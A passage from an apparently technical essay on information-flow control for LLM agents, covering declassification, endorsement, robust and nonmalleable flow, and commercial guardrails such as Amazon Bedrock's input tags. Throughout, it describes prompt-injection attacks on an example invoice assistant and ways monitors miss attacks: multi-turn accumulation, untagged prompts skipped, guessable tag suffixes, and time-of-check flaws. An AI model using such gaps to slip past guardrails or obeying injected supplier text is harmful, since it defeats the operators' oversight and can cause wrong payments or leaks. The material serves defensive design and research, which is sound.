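The budget also has to cover everyone who could pool the answers. If it resets with every conversation, a supplier can renew it by starting another. If the assistant can create helper agents and each gets a new budget, the total grows with the number of helpers. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for agents' spending budgets. In its system, an agent lends part of its own budget to any helper it creates, and the paper proves that the whole group can't spend more than the first agent was given. The proof covers only one round of loans, but the same principle would suit a leakage budget.

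### What a few bits can decide

The argument for exempting narrow values is that a fixed format leaves few possible answers, so each answer carries too few bits to contain an injected instruction or a copied secret. On this reasoning, the answer may safely influence a protected decision.

The format limits the answers only if ordinary code enforces it. A prompt that asks the quarantined model to reply "yes" or "no" doesn't prevent it from writing a paragraph. Even an enforced format doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. If an email takes over the quarantined model, the email's author can choose whether the model answers "yes" or "no" to "Does this email request a meeting?"

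Short answers protect well against injected instructions, probably better than the bit count suggests. Twenty choices from a list of labels such as "urgent" and "routine" may carry 60 bits, but the planner would have to decode them before they could act as an instruction, and nothing prompts it to do that. Short answers protect secrets less well, because the recipient may be an attacker who knows how to decode the answers. The size of the secret also matters. Twenty bits reveal little of a long contract but are more than enough for a four-digit PIN, which contains about 13. A single Boolean can reveal whether a company is about to be sold.

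The last step of the argument fails, because the number of bits in an answer doesn't determine the consequences of acting on it. Suppose the invoice assistant asks a quarantined model whether an email confirms that the goods have arrived, and pays $40,000 if the answer is yes. The supplier wrote the email and can make the answer yes. That one bit is enough to release the money, even though no injected instruction reaches the planner. Costa and colleagues justify their exemption by arguing that a Boolean alone is unlikely to cause a prompt injection. That is reasonable for a calendar event, which the user can delete, but it doesn't make an irreversible payment safe.

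A one-bit decision can also release a large amount of data. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares an agent's proposed output with the protected records and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. The researchers report very low leakage, but if the model wrongly returns SAFE, the agent can send the entire output.

Narrow types still make the consequences easier to check. With an eight-way choice, a developer can consider whether each of the eight outcomes would be acceptable if an attacker had chosen it, but free text has too many possibilities for this. In the invoice example, a "yes" could put the invoice in a queue for comparison with the warehouse's own delivery records, so the supplier could cause an unnecessary check but not a payment.

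A developer can also reduce the influence of any one source. The shopping agent does this by using the median of the review scores. If nine reviewers each give a product 8 out of 10, changing one score to 0 leaves the median at 8. An attacker would have to control about half of the reviews to change the median much.

### Structured fields that hold free text

Records can often hold more than their structure suggests. The event details in the calendar example have separate fields for the date, time and participants, but a field that accepts any string can hold an instruction. Under the FIDES ordering, a record with one Boolean and one string counts as a string, because joining the two types gives the wider one. A developer who exempts "structured data" as a category therefore also exempts any text inside it.

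Names are a common example. A supplier chooses its own company name, and an email's sender usually chooses the name shown beside the address. The assistant can avoid reading these names by using the supplier's number from the purchasing database.

File names have the same problem. In the bug-fixing agent by Jacob and colleagues, ordinary code numbers every file in the project before the run. The quarantined model returns a number, and the code replaces it with the corresponding file name, so the text comes from the project and not from the bug report. This is safe if outsiders can't add files to the project, but in a shared folder they might be able to choose the names too.

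A strict format isn't enough. A ten-digit account number, for example, has no room for an instruction, but it determines who gets the money. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, two of 1,296 attempted attacks succeeded. Both involved a request to pay a bill according to a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The invoice assistant can reduce this risk by accepting only an account that purchasing staff have already recorded for the supplier.

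Error messages are easy to overlook because they come from the company's own software. If a search fails, the tool might report "No order found for" followed by the supplier's text, and an exemption for system messages would let that text through. A fixed set of error codes avoids this, although each code still carries a few bits, which add up over repeated errors.

To handle errors, Garby and colleagues have their agent write a program and first run it on made-up data, where reading any file returns the same placeholder sentence. If the program fails, the agent uses the error message to correct it. No real file has contributed to that message, so an attacker's text can't reach the agent through it. The agent then writes a final version, which runs on the real data without further corrections.

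## Where and when an exemption applies

Exemptions for the same value can be broad or narrow. The invoice assistant's developer could declare the whole purchasing database trusted, or let a single step use an order number after ordinary code has matched it to an open order. An exemption can also start after an event, such as a confirmed payment, and end when the data changes.

### Routes between labels and points in the code

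Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish two senses of "where". *Level locality* restricts which labels information may pass between, for example by requiring supplier text to go through a checker before it becomes trusted. *Code locality* restricts which parts of a program may make an exception, for example by letting only one function endorse order numbers. Both can apply to integrity as well as secrecy.

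A lattice of labels can't express the rule that untrusted data must pass through the checker, because its permissions are transitive. If data may flow from *untrusted* to *checker* and from *checker* to *trusted*, it may also flow directly from *untrusted* to *trusted*. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) gives the example of a device that encrypts network messages. The body of each message must go through the encryption unit and the header through a bypass, and nothing may reach the network by another route.

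Standard noninterference is too strict for such a policy. It would require every payment to stay the same if we deleted all the supplier's actions, so a note couldn't affect a payment even through the checker. *Intransitive noninterference*, which Rushby bases on earlier work by Haigh and Young, deletes a supplier's action only if the checker doesn't act afterwards:

| Events before the payment | Events that may affect the payment |
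|---|---|
| Supplier writes note A, checker runs | Note A and the check |
| Checker runs, supplier writes note A | The check only |
| Supplier writes note A, checker runs, supplier writes note B | Note A and the check |

In the last row, the assistant must use the text that the checker read, not whatever the notes field contains when the assistant pays.

A checker that forwards every note without reading it satisfies Rushby's definition, and Rushby treats the checker's duties as a separate problem. Eggert and van der Meyden (2016), in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, describe how a system can also satisfy the definition while leaking the order of events. Suppose two suppliers write notes, and a different checker handles each supplier's notes. Neither checker knows which note came first, but Rushby's definition lets the payment depend on the order. A stricter definition, TA-security,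 lets the payment depend only on what each checker could have known when it acted.

Rushby also proves a condition that developers can check without comparing runs. If one component can write to a storage location and another can read it, the policy must allow a direct flow from the first to the second. The proof assumes the system confines each component to its listed reads and writes. The delivery-notes field fails this condition because suppliers write to it and the assistant reads it. To fix this, the supplier portal could write to a holding area that only the checker reads, and the checker could write approved notes to the field the assistant reads.

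### Exempting a source or a step

Taint tracking makes an exemption for a source spread. If the purchasing database is trusted, so is any summary that the assistant makes from it, and so is any later decision based on the summary. An exemption for one step leaves the original label in place:

| | Exempt the source | Exempt one step |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Treat the purchasing database as trusted | Let the lookup use an order number that matches an open order |
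| Where it applies | Everywhere the data goes | At that step |
| If a developer adds a new tool | The tool accepts the data as trusted | The tool still treats the data as untrusted |
| Typical failure | An outsider gains write access to the source | Another route to the same action avoids the step |

An exemption granted at one point in the code can still have effects elsewhere. LLMbda's `endorse` command runs at one point, but it produces a trusted copy of a value that can go anywhere. An exemption for a step stays local only if it covers a particular use of the value.

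An exception can also come from the code itself. *A New Enforcement on Declassification with Reachability Analysis* builds its list of permitted downward flows from the declassification commands in the program, on the grounds that developers should decide where to make exceptions. This keeps the policy and the code consistent, but it also means that a declassification command written by mistake is automatically permitted. If the policy is written separately, a reviewer can compare the code with it.

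Researchers also disagree about how much a marked point should cover. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss this program, in which brackets mark permitted releases:

`if h = 0 then [l := h1] else [l := h2]`

Suppose a program is allowed to release either of two secrets, h1 and h2, and chooses between them by testing whether a third secret, h, is zero. Its choice can reveal the result of the test. A definition by Dam accepts this program, but one by Mantel and Sands rejects it unless the program separately declassifies that result. The stricter definition is the safer model for agents because they make many such choices.

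### After an event, rarely or slowly

Sabelfeld and Sands divide rules about when data may be released into three kinds. A *relative* rule permits a release after some other event, such as sending a software key once the seller has confirmed payment. A *probabilistic* rule allows a small chance of a leak. A *complexity-based* rule permits a release if the time an attacker would need to exploit it grows too quickly with the size of the secret for the attack to be practical.

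Relative rules make sense for integrity. For example, the assistant could refuse to act on an invoice until ordinary code has verified the supplier's digital signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the supplier's signing key approved exactly this text. It doesn't show that the amount is right, and it stays valid if someone sends the same invoice twice, so the assistant must still compare the invoice with the order and check whether the company has already paid it.

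The event also needs a trustworthy record. If the rule is "ship after payment", the confirmation should come from the bank, not from an email saying the money is on its way. For secrecy, Sabelfeld and Sands add that the condition itself must not reveal a secret. They consider rules about "when" especially hard to enforce, because the mechanism has to establish that the condition holds at every release.

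A low error rate protects integrity less well, because an attacker can try again. If a checker wrongly approves one malicious note in 1,000 and the errors are independent, a supplier who sends 1,000 malicious notes has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An exemption that relies on a low error rate is reasonable only if something limits both the number of attempts and the damage from each success.

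Slowness is less useful still, because the agent only has to read a malicious instruction once for it to do harm.

### Rescanning conversation history

One common exemption depends on both where text appears and when it arrived. It skips text in the conversation history because a monitor checked it when it first arrived. AWS lists this as a use case for its guardrails, noting that earlier messages "may have already been evaluated", and cites better performance and lower cost as benefits.

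Skipping messages that have already been checked can greatly reduce the work of monitoring. In a conversation of 20 equally long messages, checking each message once takes 20 units of work, while rechecking the whole history after every message takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. But the argument for skipping the history holds only if the text and the policy haven't changed since the messages were checked, and the messages don't acquire a new meaning in combination.

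A message in the history may differ from the text that the monitor checked. The application may have shortened or summarised it to save space, or stored the wrong version. For example, AWS's guardrail can mask personal data in a response before returning it, but an application that saves the original response puts the unmasked text in the history. Comparing a hash of each message with the hash recorded at the check would detect both problems. It would also identify messages with no recorded check, such as tool results that the application never sent to the monitor.

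**The same policy.** According to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters to address new attacks, and the updates apply automatically, so text that passed last month might fail today. This matters much more for an agent that keeps its memory for a year than in a ten-minute conversation.

Data marked as checked may also have been checked for a different problem. AWS's *Concepts* describes an interface that lets each step of an agent loop request its own combination of checks for harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information. The interface runs only the requested checks, so a message that passed the harmful-content check may not have been checked for prompt attacks. A reusable verdict should therefore record which check produced it and the settings and model version that check used.

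The premise that data gains no new meaning in combination can fail even with a perfect monitor. Sabelfeld and Sands mention a one-time pad, a random key used once to encrypt a message. Suppose someone encrypts the price 4000 by adding the key 7319 digit by digit and dropping the carries, which gives 1319. Neither the key nor the result reveals anything about the price on its own, but anyone who has both can recover it by subtracting the key from the result digit by digit, without borrowing. If the two numbers are sent in separate messages, a leak filter that reads only the newest message can't detect the leak, because the second message has the same distribution for every price.

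Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of failure for conversations in general. Let g(tᵢ) be a risk score for turn i alone, and let G(tᵢ) be a score that also uses the earlier turns. Risk has accumulated if the conversation as a whole violates the policy and

g(tᵢ) < τ for every turn, but G(tᵢ) ≥ θ for at least one turn,

where τ and θ are the alarm thresholds. The causes they list include harmless-looking questions whose answers add up to a prohibited procedure, and small disclosures that together identify a person. Another is misleading text planted in the history, which works because systems usually treat earlier messages as trusted context.

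Monitors that read the whole conversation can detect many of these cases, but they vary widely. Mishra and colleagues tested them on 750 conversations with gradually escalating attacks and 222 ordinary ones, all with three user turns. The length had to match because the source of the attacks, a collection called CoSafe, used three turns for gradual attacks and one for its other conversations, so counting turns separated them perfectly. The score below is the probability that a monitor rates a random attack as riskier than a random ordinary conversation, with 0.5 for guessing:

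| Monitor | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net, the researchers' own model, trained only on synthetic conversations | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 |

These scores may be too high, because the attacks and the ordinary conversations came from different collections and a monitor could tell them apart by style. Still, Llama Guard 3's low score shows that a monitor can have access to the history and use it poorly.

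Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces a classifier that reads only inputs with one that judges each part of the output in the context of the full conversation, to catch outputs that look harmless in isolation. The new classifier uses about 50% more compute than the previous system because it reads outputs with a larger model.

Stored verdicts on individual messages are enough when they determine the verdict on the whole history. A label system can reuse old labels without rereading the text, as long as they were right, because the label of a history is the join of its messages' labels. Filters that judge meaning can't rely on stored verdicts in this way. For these filters, a reasonable compromise is to check each new message as it arrives and the whole history before a consequential action. If the 20-message conversation leads to one payment, this takes 40 units of work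 instead of 210.

### Trusted sources that change

An exemption for a trusted source relies on similar premises, and the most fragile is that the source hasn't changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, in which an agent checks something, such as a file or a reply from a web service, and uses it after someone has modified it. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent plans a click and before it clicks.

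Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark of 66 user tasks and tried three defenses: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the data for changes, and fusing tools so that less can happen between the check and the use. Together, they reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%, which isn't enough for payments. A more dependable method is to save the copy that passed the check and use only that copy. If the action needs current data, such as a bank balance, the tool can compare version numbers immediately before acting and repeat the check if they differ.

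Version numbers help when an exemption depends on the content. If it depends on who writes the content, it remains valid when the same trusted people make changes. For example, purchasing staff can change prices every day without invalidating an exemption for prices. But if the company lets suppliers write to an exempt field, the exemption should end immediately, even if they haven't written anything yet. The application could link the exemption to the field's list of permitted writers and cancel it whenever someone is added.

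Cancelling an exemption doesn't remove text that the assistant has already read. Eggert and van der Meyden show that even defining security is harder when permissions change over time. Every flow is either permitted or prohibited under a fixed policy, but when the policy changes, a definition based on what it permits can disagree with one based on what it prohibits. The two definitions agree exactly when the policy satisfies a condition called locality, which concerns the information each component has about the current policy. For the invoice assistant, the simplest safe response to a cancelled exemption is to start a new conversation and reload the order under the new labels.

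### A release that works only once

*Agent libOS* limits an exception much more tightly than an exemption for a source or a step does. It handles an agent's access to files, tools and outside services, and it separates permission to perform an operation from permission to send particular data to a particular recipient. Suppose the invoice assistant needs to email a secret price to an outside accountant. If the company's rules allow this only with approval, the release works as follows:

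1. The system, not the model, identifies the recipient and works out the labels of the data.
2. A person approves one release. It specifies the agent process and operation, the recipient, a fingerprint of the content, the versions and labels of the source data, the policies in force and a deadline.
3. The system reserves the release, then checks these details again immediately before sending.
4. Sending the email uses up the release. If a crash makes it unclear whether the email went out, the release still counts as used and the system doesn't resend automatically.

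If someone edits the order after the approval, the source version no longer matches and the email doesn't go out. The price keeps its secret label, so another email needs another release. The agent can't avoid the release by passing the price to a helper agent, because messages between agents keep their labels.

Approval to send data affects only confidentiality. It can't waive the minimum integrity level that each operation may set. Permanently changing a label requires a separate administrative permission, which the model's memory tools can't request.

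These details cover the first two premises of the "already checked" argument, since the release fails if the text or the policy changes. But the release doesn't record what the recipient already has, so someone could approve an encrypted price on Monday and its key on Tuesday, which together reveal the price. The design also depends on careful reviewers, but Anthropic's users approved nearly every request when asked one at a time.

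In 33 scripted tasks, *Agent libOS* allowed none of the unauthorised actions and blocked none of the permitted ones, with 119 actions counted for each measure. The same tasks were also run with a simple wrapper that required confirmation before tool calls but had no check at the point where an operation takes effect. Of the 64 actions that took effect with the wrapper, 20 were unauthorised. The scripts test the enforcement code, not a model's judgement. In a separate test with a real model, all 12 runs were safe and completed their tasks, but with so few runs the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%.

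*Agent libOS* doesn't claim to guarantee noninterference or prevent prompt injection. Untrusted text can still change the agent's plan and lead to a harmful action that the task's permissions allow. For example, an injected note could make the invoice assistant pay the wrong amount, unless the company sets an integrity requirement for payments and the note's label doesn't meet it. The system can't reverse a completed payment. It also isn't an operating-system sandbox, so a program it has authorised to run may act outside its checks.

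## Who decides: robust declassification and its extensions

Even a narrow, short-lived exemption can do harm if an attacker controls it. Suppose the invoice assistant may tell a supplier the agreed price of one order per conversation. If the assistant takes the order number from the supplier's email, the supplier can get a competitor's price by entering the competitor's order number. The rule limits how much the assistant releases and when, but it still lets the supplier choose whose price the assistant releases.

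Zdancewic and Myers addressed this problem in 2001 with robust declassification, which requires only that an attacker learn nothing extra by tampering. It doesn't list the secrets that a program may release.

### Active and passive attackers

A passive attacker reads whatever is public. An active attacker also changes untrusted data. As Sabelfeld and Sands put the condition, if a passive attacker can't tell apart two memories that differ only in their secrets, then no active attacker can either. Let sₐ(m) be what the attacker observes when the secret is m and the attacker carries out attack a, and let s₀(m) be what the attacker observes without interfering. Robust declassification requires

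s₀(m) = s₀(n) implies sₐ(m) = sₐ(n)

for every attack a and every two secret values m and n.

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate the idea with a short program. It copies the secret z into the public variable y if x is true, and otherwise does nothing:

```
if x then
    y := declassify(z)
else skip
```

Whether this is robust depends on what the attacker can change:

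| The attacker can change | A passive attacker learns | An active attacker learns | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, which starts as false | Nothing | z, by making x true | No |
| z, while x is true | The original z | Another secret, by getting it copied into z | No |
| Neither | z if x is true, otherwise nothing | The same | Yes |

Whether an exemption is robust therefore depends on the attacker. An exemption in the invoice assistant may be robust against suppliers, who can write only delivery notes and emails, but not against purchasing staff, who can edit the orders.

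Robustness is stricter than a rule about who can release data. A supplier has no permission to release prices, but the assistant does. If an injected note leads the assistant to send out a price, the release satisfies the permission rule but violates robustness. Myers and colleagues make the same comparison with access control, which stops attackers from declassifying data themselves but not from influencing someone else's decision to do so.

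Robustness also simplifies review. If it holds, a developer can examine what the system releases when nobody interferes and know that no attack will extract more, without considering every note a supplier might write.

### The rule for agents

In an agent, x corresponds to the decision to grant an exemption, and z to the data that the exemption covers. Control of either one is enough to break robustness, so an exemption has to meet two conditions:

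- Untrusted data must not influence whether the exemption applies.
- Untrusted data must not influence what it covers.

Programming languages enforce this by allowing declassification only at points that untrusted data could not have affected. A label system can do the same for an agent. Before releasing a price, it would check that the release request came from a trusted context and that the order number is trusted. In the opening example, the order number comes from an email, so the check fails.

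Now suppose an agent reads a web page, judges it harmless and adds it to the list of trusted sources. Whoever wrote the page has influenced that judgement, perhaps by formatting the page like official documentation. This is an endorsement, whereas the 2001 condition concerns secrets. But the same objection applies, and once the agent trusts the page, the page can influence later releases as well. The agent would need some basis for its decision that the page's author doesn't control:

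| Basis for trusting the page | Can the page's author influence the decision? |
|---|---|
| The agent read it and found nothing wrong | Yes |
| A quarantined model read it and answered "safe" | Yes, although only through one bit |
| It is on a site that the company listed beforehand | Not unless outsiders can write to the site |
| It has a valid signature from the company's documentation team | Not without the signing key |

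A better model makes the page's author work harder in the first two rows, but the decision still depends on the author's text.

By this standard every injection filter breaks the rule, because the text being checked affects whether it gets through. Filters are still useful if the agent can add restrictions when a filter raises an alarm, but doesn't change an untrusted label to a trusted one when it raises none. An attacker who can trigger alarms may delay a payment, which is usually a smaller problem than being able to cause one.

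### Qualified robustness

Strict robustness rules out many ordinary systems, including login pages. The visitor chooses the guess, and the guess determines what they learn about the password. Someone who enters 1234 learns whether the password is 1234.

Myers and colleagues therefore introduced a weaker condition, qualified robustness, in 2004 and developed it further in 2006. It lets a program endorse an untrusted value and then use that value to decide what to release. The definition treats every value as a possible result of the endorsement, so it does not matter which one the attacker supplied. Any influence that bypasses the endorsement still counts as a violation.

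Suppose a supplier asks whether the company has paid a certain order. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to that supplier and endorses the number, and the assistant then looks up the order and replies. This design satisfies qualified robustness. A version that endorsed the number without checking whose order it was would also satisfy it, because the definition does not depend on the endorsed value. A reviewer can use the guarantee to see where suppliers can exert influence, but must still judge whether the check there is good enough.

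### The sealed-bid auction

Even a careful check on an endorsed value can miss a problem, because people can supply values that they are unable to read. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, show this with an auction between Alice and Bob, run by an auctioneer whom both trust. With some prices filled in, it goes as follows:

1. Alice bids $500. The label on her bid lets nobody read it until both Alice and Bob agree to release it.
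2. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice can't change it alone, and broadcasts it still sealed.
3. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can compute with it. He sets his own bid to Alice's plus $1 and gives the result the same secrecy label, which the label rules allow.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and opens both. Bob wins with $501.

Some encryption schemes are malleable, meaning that someone can turn the encryption of one value into the encryption of a related value without decrypting it. Cryptographers call this kind of change mauling.

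Robust declassification doesn't prevent the attack once the auctioneer has endorsed the bids, because the auctioneer then opens only trusted data. In step 4, the auctioneer mistakenly treats the $501 as Bob's own choice. Cecchetti and colleagues rule this out with *transparent endorsement*, which permits an endorsement only if whoever supplied the data could read it. Bob couldn't read a bid that contained Alice's, so the auctioneer must not endorse it.

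Changing the labels fixes the auction. If Alice's bid is secret to Alice alone and Bob's is secret to Bob alone, the label rules stop Alice's bid from flowing into Bob's. The original labels let Bob mix the bids because both had the same secrecy label, even though requiring two people's consent made the labels look more protective.

A login page can have the same flaw. If its code labels the visitor's guess as secret, a faulty or malicious part of the program could pass the stored password itself as the guess, since secret data may flow into a secret input. The page then endorses the "guess", which matches, and lets the visitor in. Cecchetti and colleagues note that this program would pass the checks of Jif, the Java-based tool mentioned earlier.

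Agents make mauling easier because they do the computing for the attacker. Suppose the invoice assistant collects quotes for a new order. One supplier quotes $5,000. A rival's email offers "a dollar less than your lowest quote", and the assistant, which has read both emails, records $4,999. The rival has undercut the first quote without seeing it, as precisely as Bob outbid Alice. To prevent this, the developer can have a separate quarantined model read each email on its own, so that each recorded quote depends only on its supplier's text.

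### Nonmalleable information flow

Cecchetti and colleagues combine robust declassification and transparent endorsement into *nonmalleable information flow*. Robust declassification allows only trusted data to cause a release, so secrecy depends on integrity. Transparent endorsement allows data to become trusted only if its supplier could read it, so integrity also depends on secrecy.

With the simple two-part labels, where "public" means that the attacker can read the data, the combined rule works out as follows:

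| Label | May a program declassify it? | May a program endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| (trusted, secret) | Yes | It is already trusted |
| (untrusted, public) | It is already public | Yes |
| (untrusted, secret) | No, because an attacker may have chosen what it contains | No, because an attacker may have supplied it without being able to read it |

The bottom row affects agents most, because a model that reads a secret and an outsider's text in the same conversation produces output with this label. LLMbda's ordinary `endorse` command has no such restriction. In the earlier example, it could turn a summary of the agreed price and a supplier's email from (untrusted, secret) into (trusted, secret). Transparent endorsement would forbid that, since the supplier couldn't read the price. The developer would have to extract and endorse what the assistant needs from the email before combining it with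 the price.

### A new version of the definitions

*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) redefines all of these properties with a method from cryptography. The new definitions compare attackers rather than runs with different secrets. A program is secure if every attack by a realistic attacker has the same effect as some attack by a weaker, imaginary one. The realistic attacker's extra powers are then useless. The effect includes the program's trusted outputs and what the attacker learns.

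Each property corresponds to a different imaginary attacker:

| Property | How the weaker attacker may change untrusted data | May it read public data while the program runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Not at all | No |
| Robust declassification | Not at all | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Only to values it supplies itself | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Only to values it supplies itself | Yes |

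In the auction, Bob can set his bid to Alice's plus $1. If he had to bid a fixed amount instead, he couldn't do this for every bid Alice might make, so the auction violates nonmalleable information flow.

In 2017, nonmalleable information flow combined two requirements. Under the new definitions, it is the weakest of the four properties, because its imaginary attacker can do everything the other three imaginary attackers can. The login page shows why this weaker property is useful. Visitors choose their own guesses and learn from the answers, so the page satisfies neither robust declassification nor transparent endorsement in the new sense. But if visitors can read their own guesses, mauling gives them no advantage, and the page satisfies nonmalleable information flow.

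The 2017 definition recorded an event each time a program endorsed or declassified something, and compared those records. Kanniwadi and Myers consider only what a program does. Suppose the auctioneer endorses both bids as before but always announces 0, so Bob's trick can't affect the result. The old definition rejects this program because of the recorded endorsements, while the new one accepts it. By the same reasoning, an exemption that can't affect any outcome is harmless, even if it looks suspicious in a log.

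The new definition also handles attackers who learn less by interfering than by watching. Consider a program that sets a public variable p to u1 if the secret s is true, and to 1 − u2 if s is false. The attacker controls u1 and u2, which both start at 0. A passive attacker learns the secret, because p ends up as 0 if s is true and 1 if s is false. An attacker who sets u1 to 1 gets p = 1 in both cases and learns nothing. If a definition required all attacks to reveal the same information, this pointless attack would make the program insecure. The definition in the 2017 paper needed extra conditions to exclude such cases. Under the new definition, the program is robust because a passive attacker who knows s can work out what any other attacker would have observed.

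Askarov and Myers had found a more serious gap in earlier definitions, which automatically counted a program as robust if it never finished, even if it released secrets improperly along the way. This made the definitions useless for servers, as they would be for an assistant that runs all day. Kanniwadi and Myers compare the events throughout a run, and allow two runs to differ only in that one stops producing events at some point and never resumes.

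Their main theorem is that if a program passes an automatic check of its labels, a realistic attacker can achieve no more than one who can only supply the values the program endorses and read the values it declassifies. An auditor could then review only the endorsement and declassification statements. Kanniwadi and Myers extend the result to systems whose participants distrust each other, where it must hold for each possible attacker separately. In the quotes example, that would mean treating each supplier in turn as the attacker.

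The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theorem. A guarantee like this would be very useful for agents, because a reviewer would need to read only the list of exemptions. But the theorem applies to programs in a small language of assignments, conditionals and loops, not to an agent whose model chooses each step after reading the previous result.

### Amazon's input tags

Robustness is also a useful test for commercial monitors. In Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models, an application can tag part of a prompt, and the guardrail then checks only that part. If there are no tags, most filters check the whole prompt. But according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the prompt-attack filter does not check untagged prompts sent through InvokeModel, one of Bedrock's basic interfaces, or its streaming version.

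AWS explains that a developer's own instructions look much like an attack. "You are a banking assistant" and "You are a chemistry expert" have the same form, and the filter relies on tags to identify which came from the user. A developer who forgets the tags therefore exempts the whole prompt from this filter. The other filters still run, so the gap is easy to miss.

Each tag ends with a suffix of 1 to 20 letters and digits, which the application chooses. AWS recommends a new random suffix for every request. If the suffix never changed, a malicious user could end the tagged region early and place the rest of a message outside it. The user's text would then determine what the guardrail skips, which violates the second condition of the rule for agents. Length matters too, because a one-character suffix has only 62 possible values, while a 20-character suffix has about 7 × 10³⁵. A new suffix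 each time also limits the harm if the model reveals one by repeating its prompt.

A random suffix protects the boundary between checked and unchecked text, but it can't ensure that the application put the boundary in the right place. If the developer's code tags everything from outside, attackers can't affect which text gets tagged. But if a model reads the search results and decides which ones need tags, a malicious result can influence whether it is exempted.

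### Who may override the tags

A company may have hundreds of applications, and its security team can't review how each one uses tags. Since April 2026, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes, a central administrator has been able to enforce one guardrail on all Bedrock model calls across an organisation's accounts. The administrator also decides whether the guardrail respects the tags that applications add. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* defines two modes, with separate settings for system prompts and for conversation messages:

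| Mode | If the application adds tags | If there are no tags |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive (the default) | Checks everything | Checks everything |
| Selective, for messages | Checks only the tagged text | Checks everything |
| Selective, for system prompts | Checks only the tagged text | Checks nothing |

In comprehensive mode, an application can't use tags to exempt any of its input from the enforced guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* calls this the safer default for administrators who don't want to rely on callers. It recommends selective mode for those who trust callers to tag the right text and want to avoid unnecessary processing.

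Applications can still add their own checks. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), which documents a preview version, explains that if the organisation, the account and the individual request each specify a guardrail, all three apply and the most restrictive setting takes precedence. This division of authority is sensible because a developer's mistake in one application can't weaken the central policy. However, the administrator can exempt whole models from enforcement.

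These settings control only who may make an exemption, and robustness requires more than that. An administrator who chooses selective mode trusts every caller to be honest and competent, and assumes that attackers can't influence where the callers' code puts the tags. Comprehensive mode removes that risk. Besides costing more, it may raise more false alarms on trusted text that resembles an attack.

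### Endorsing before reading

RANDORI, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, decides what to trust before it reads any outside data. It practises on made-up data, then writes the final program for the task, including any `endorse` commands. The program opens real files only after the agent has finished writing it, so an injected instruction can't make the agent add an endorsement. If the user's request and the developer's instructions are trustworthy, the decision to endorse meets the first condition of the rule for agents.

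The second condition is harder to meet. The program can specify in advance that it will trust the account number in a certain file, but whoever wrote the file chose the number. The two attacks that succeeded in the banking tests exploited this. Garby and colleagues defend such endorsements as delegation, since a user who says "pay the bill in this file" has authorised the agent to trust the file. That is reasonable if the user has read the bill, but much less so if it arrived by email and nobody has opened it.

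Deciding in advance also doesn't limit how much the agent trusts. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing prevents an over-permissive planner from endorsing freely.

Garby and colleagues also propose a function called `robust_endorse`, the stricter command mentioned earlier that keeps one endorsement from enabling others. It uses an additional mark, E, for data that has already been through an endorsement:

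1. The function checks whether the value has the mark E. If so, the program stops.
2. Otherwise, the function endorses the value and adds E to its label.
3. Anything that the program later computes from the value also gets the mark, because labels accumulate and ordinary computation never removes them.

Code written by a model may use this function but not the plain `endorse` command. The check has to stop the program instead of choosing another branch, because a branch that depended on the value's label would make the context untrusted, and the endorsement inside it would have no effect.

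The extra mark makes policies harder to write, because every policy that requires trusted data must now specify whether endorsed data is acceptable. That choice could also be useful, since a calendar tool could accept endorsed values while a payment tool could require an account number that has never needed endorsement.

`robust_endorse` prevents one endorsement from leading to others, but it doesn't make the first one safe. According to Garby and colleagues' analysis, it would not block any of the banking agent's endorsements, because each one acts directly on a value from a file. For the same reason, it would not have stopped the two successful attacks.

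Garby and colleagues don't yet have a formal definition of what the function guarantees, and they explain why one is hard to find. In these two programs, u1 and u2 are untrusted:

`if endorse(u1) then endorse(u2) else {}`

`endorse(if u1 then u2 else {})`

Both programs return the same value with the same label. The first lets an attacker's value, u1, determine whether it endorses u2, while the second always performs one endorsement. A definition based only on results can't distinguish them. Kanniwadi and Myers would count that as a strength, because a difference that never affects the outcome can't hurt anyone. But for someone auditing an agent's endorsements, it matters who could trigger them.

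### FIDES and trusted tool calls

Costa and colleagues describe one of the policies in their planner, FIDES, as a form of robust declassification. The description fits any policy that lets private data leave only through a tool call with a trusted label, because an attacker whose text never reached the planner can't have caused the call or chosen its recipient.

An attacker who can't redirect a message may still be able to influence its contents. In the earlier example, where FIDES forwards the top three emails to Slack, an injected instruction can't change where the message goes, but an outsider who sends an email at the right moment can push another out of the top three and so change which private emails the recipient gets. This influence is slight and probably harmless. It would be more worrying if the user had asked for a summary, because an injection in one email could change the quarantined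 model's summary of the other two.

The agent could satisfy the condition strictly by basing the selection on something outsiders can't alter, such as the identifiers of three emails the user has picked.

### Mistakes by trusted people

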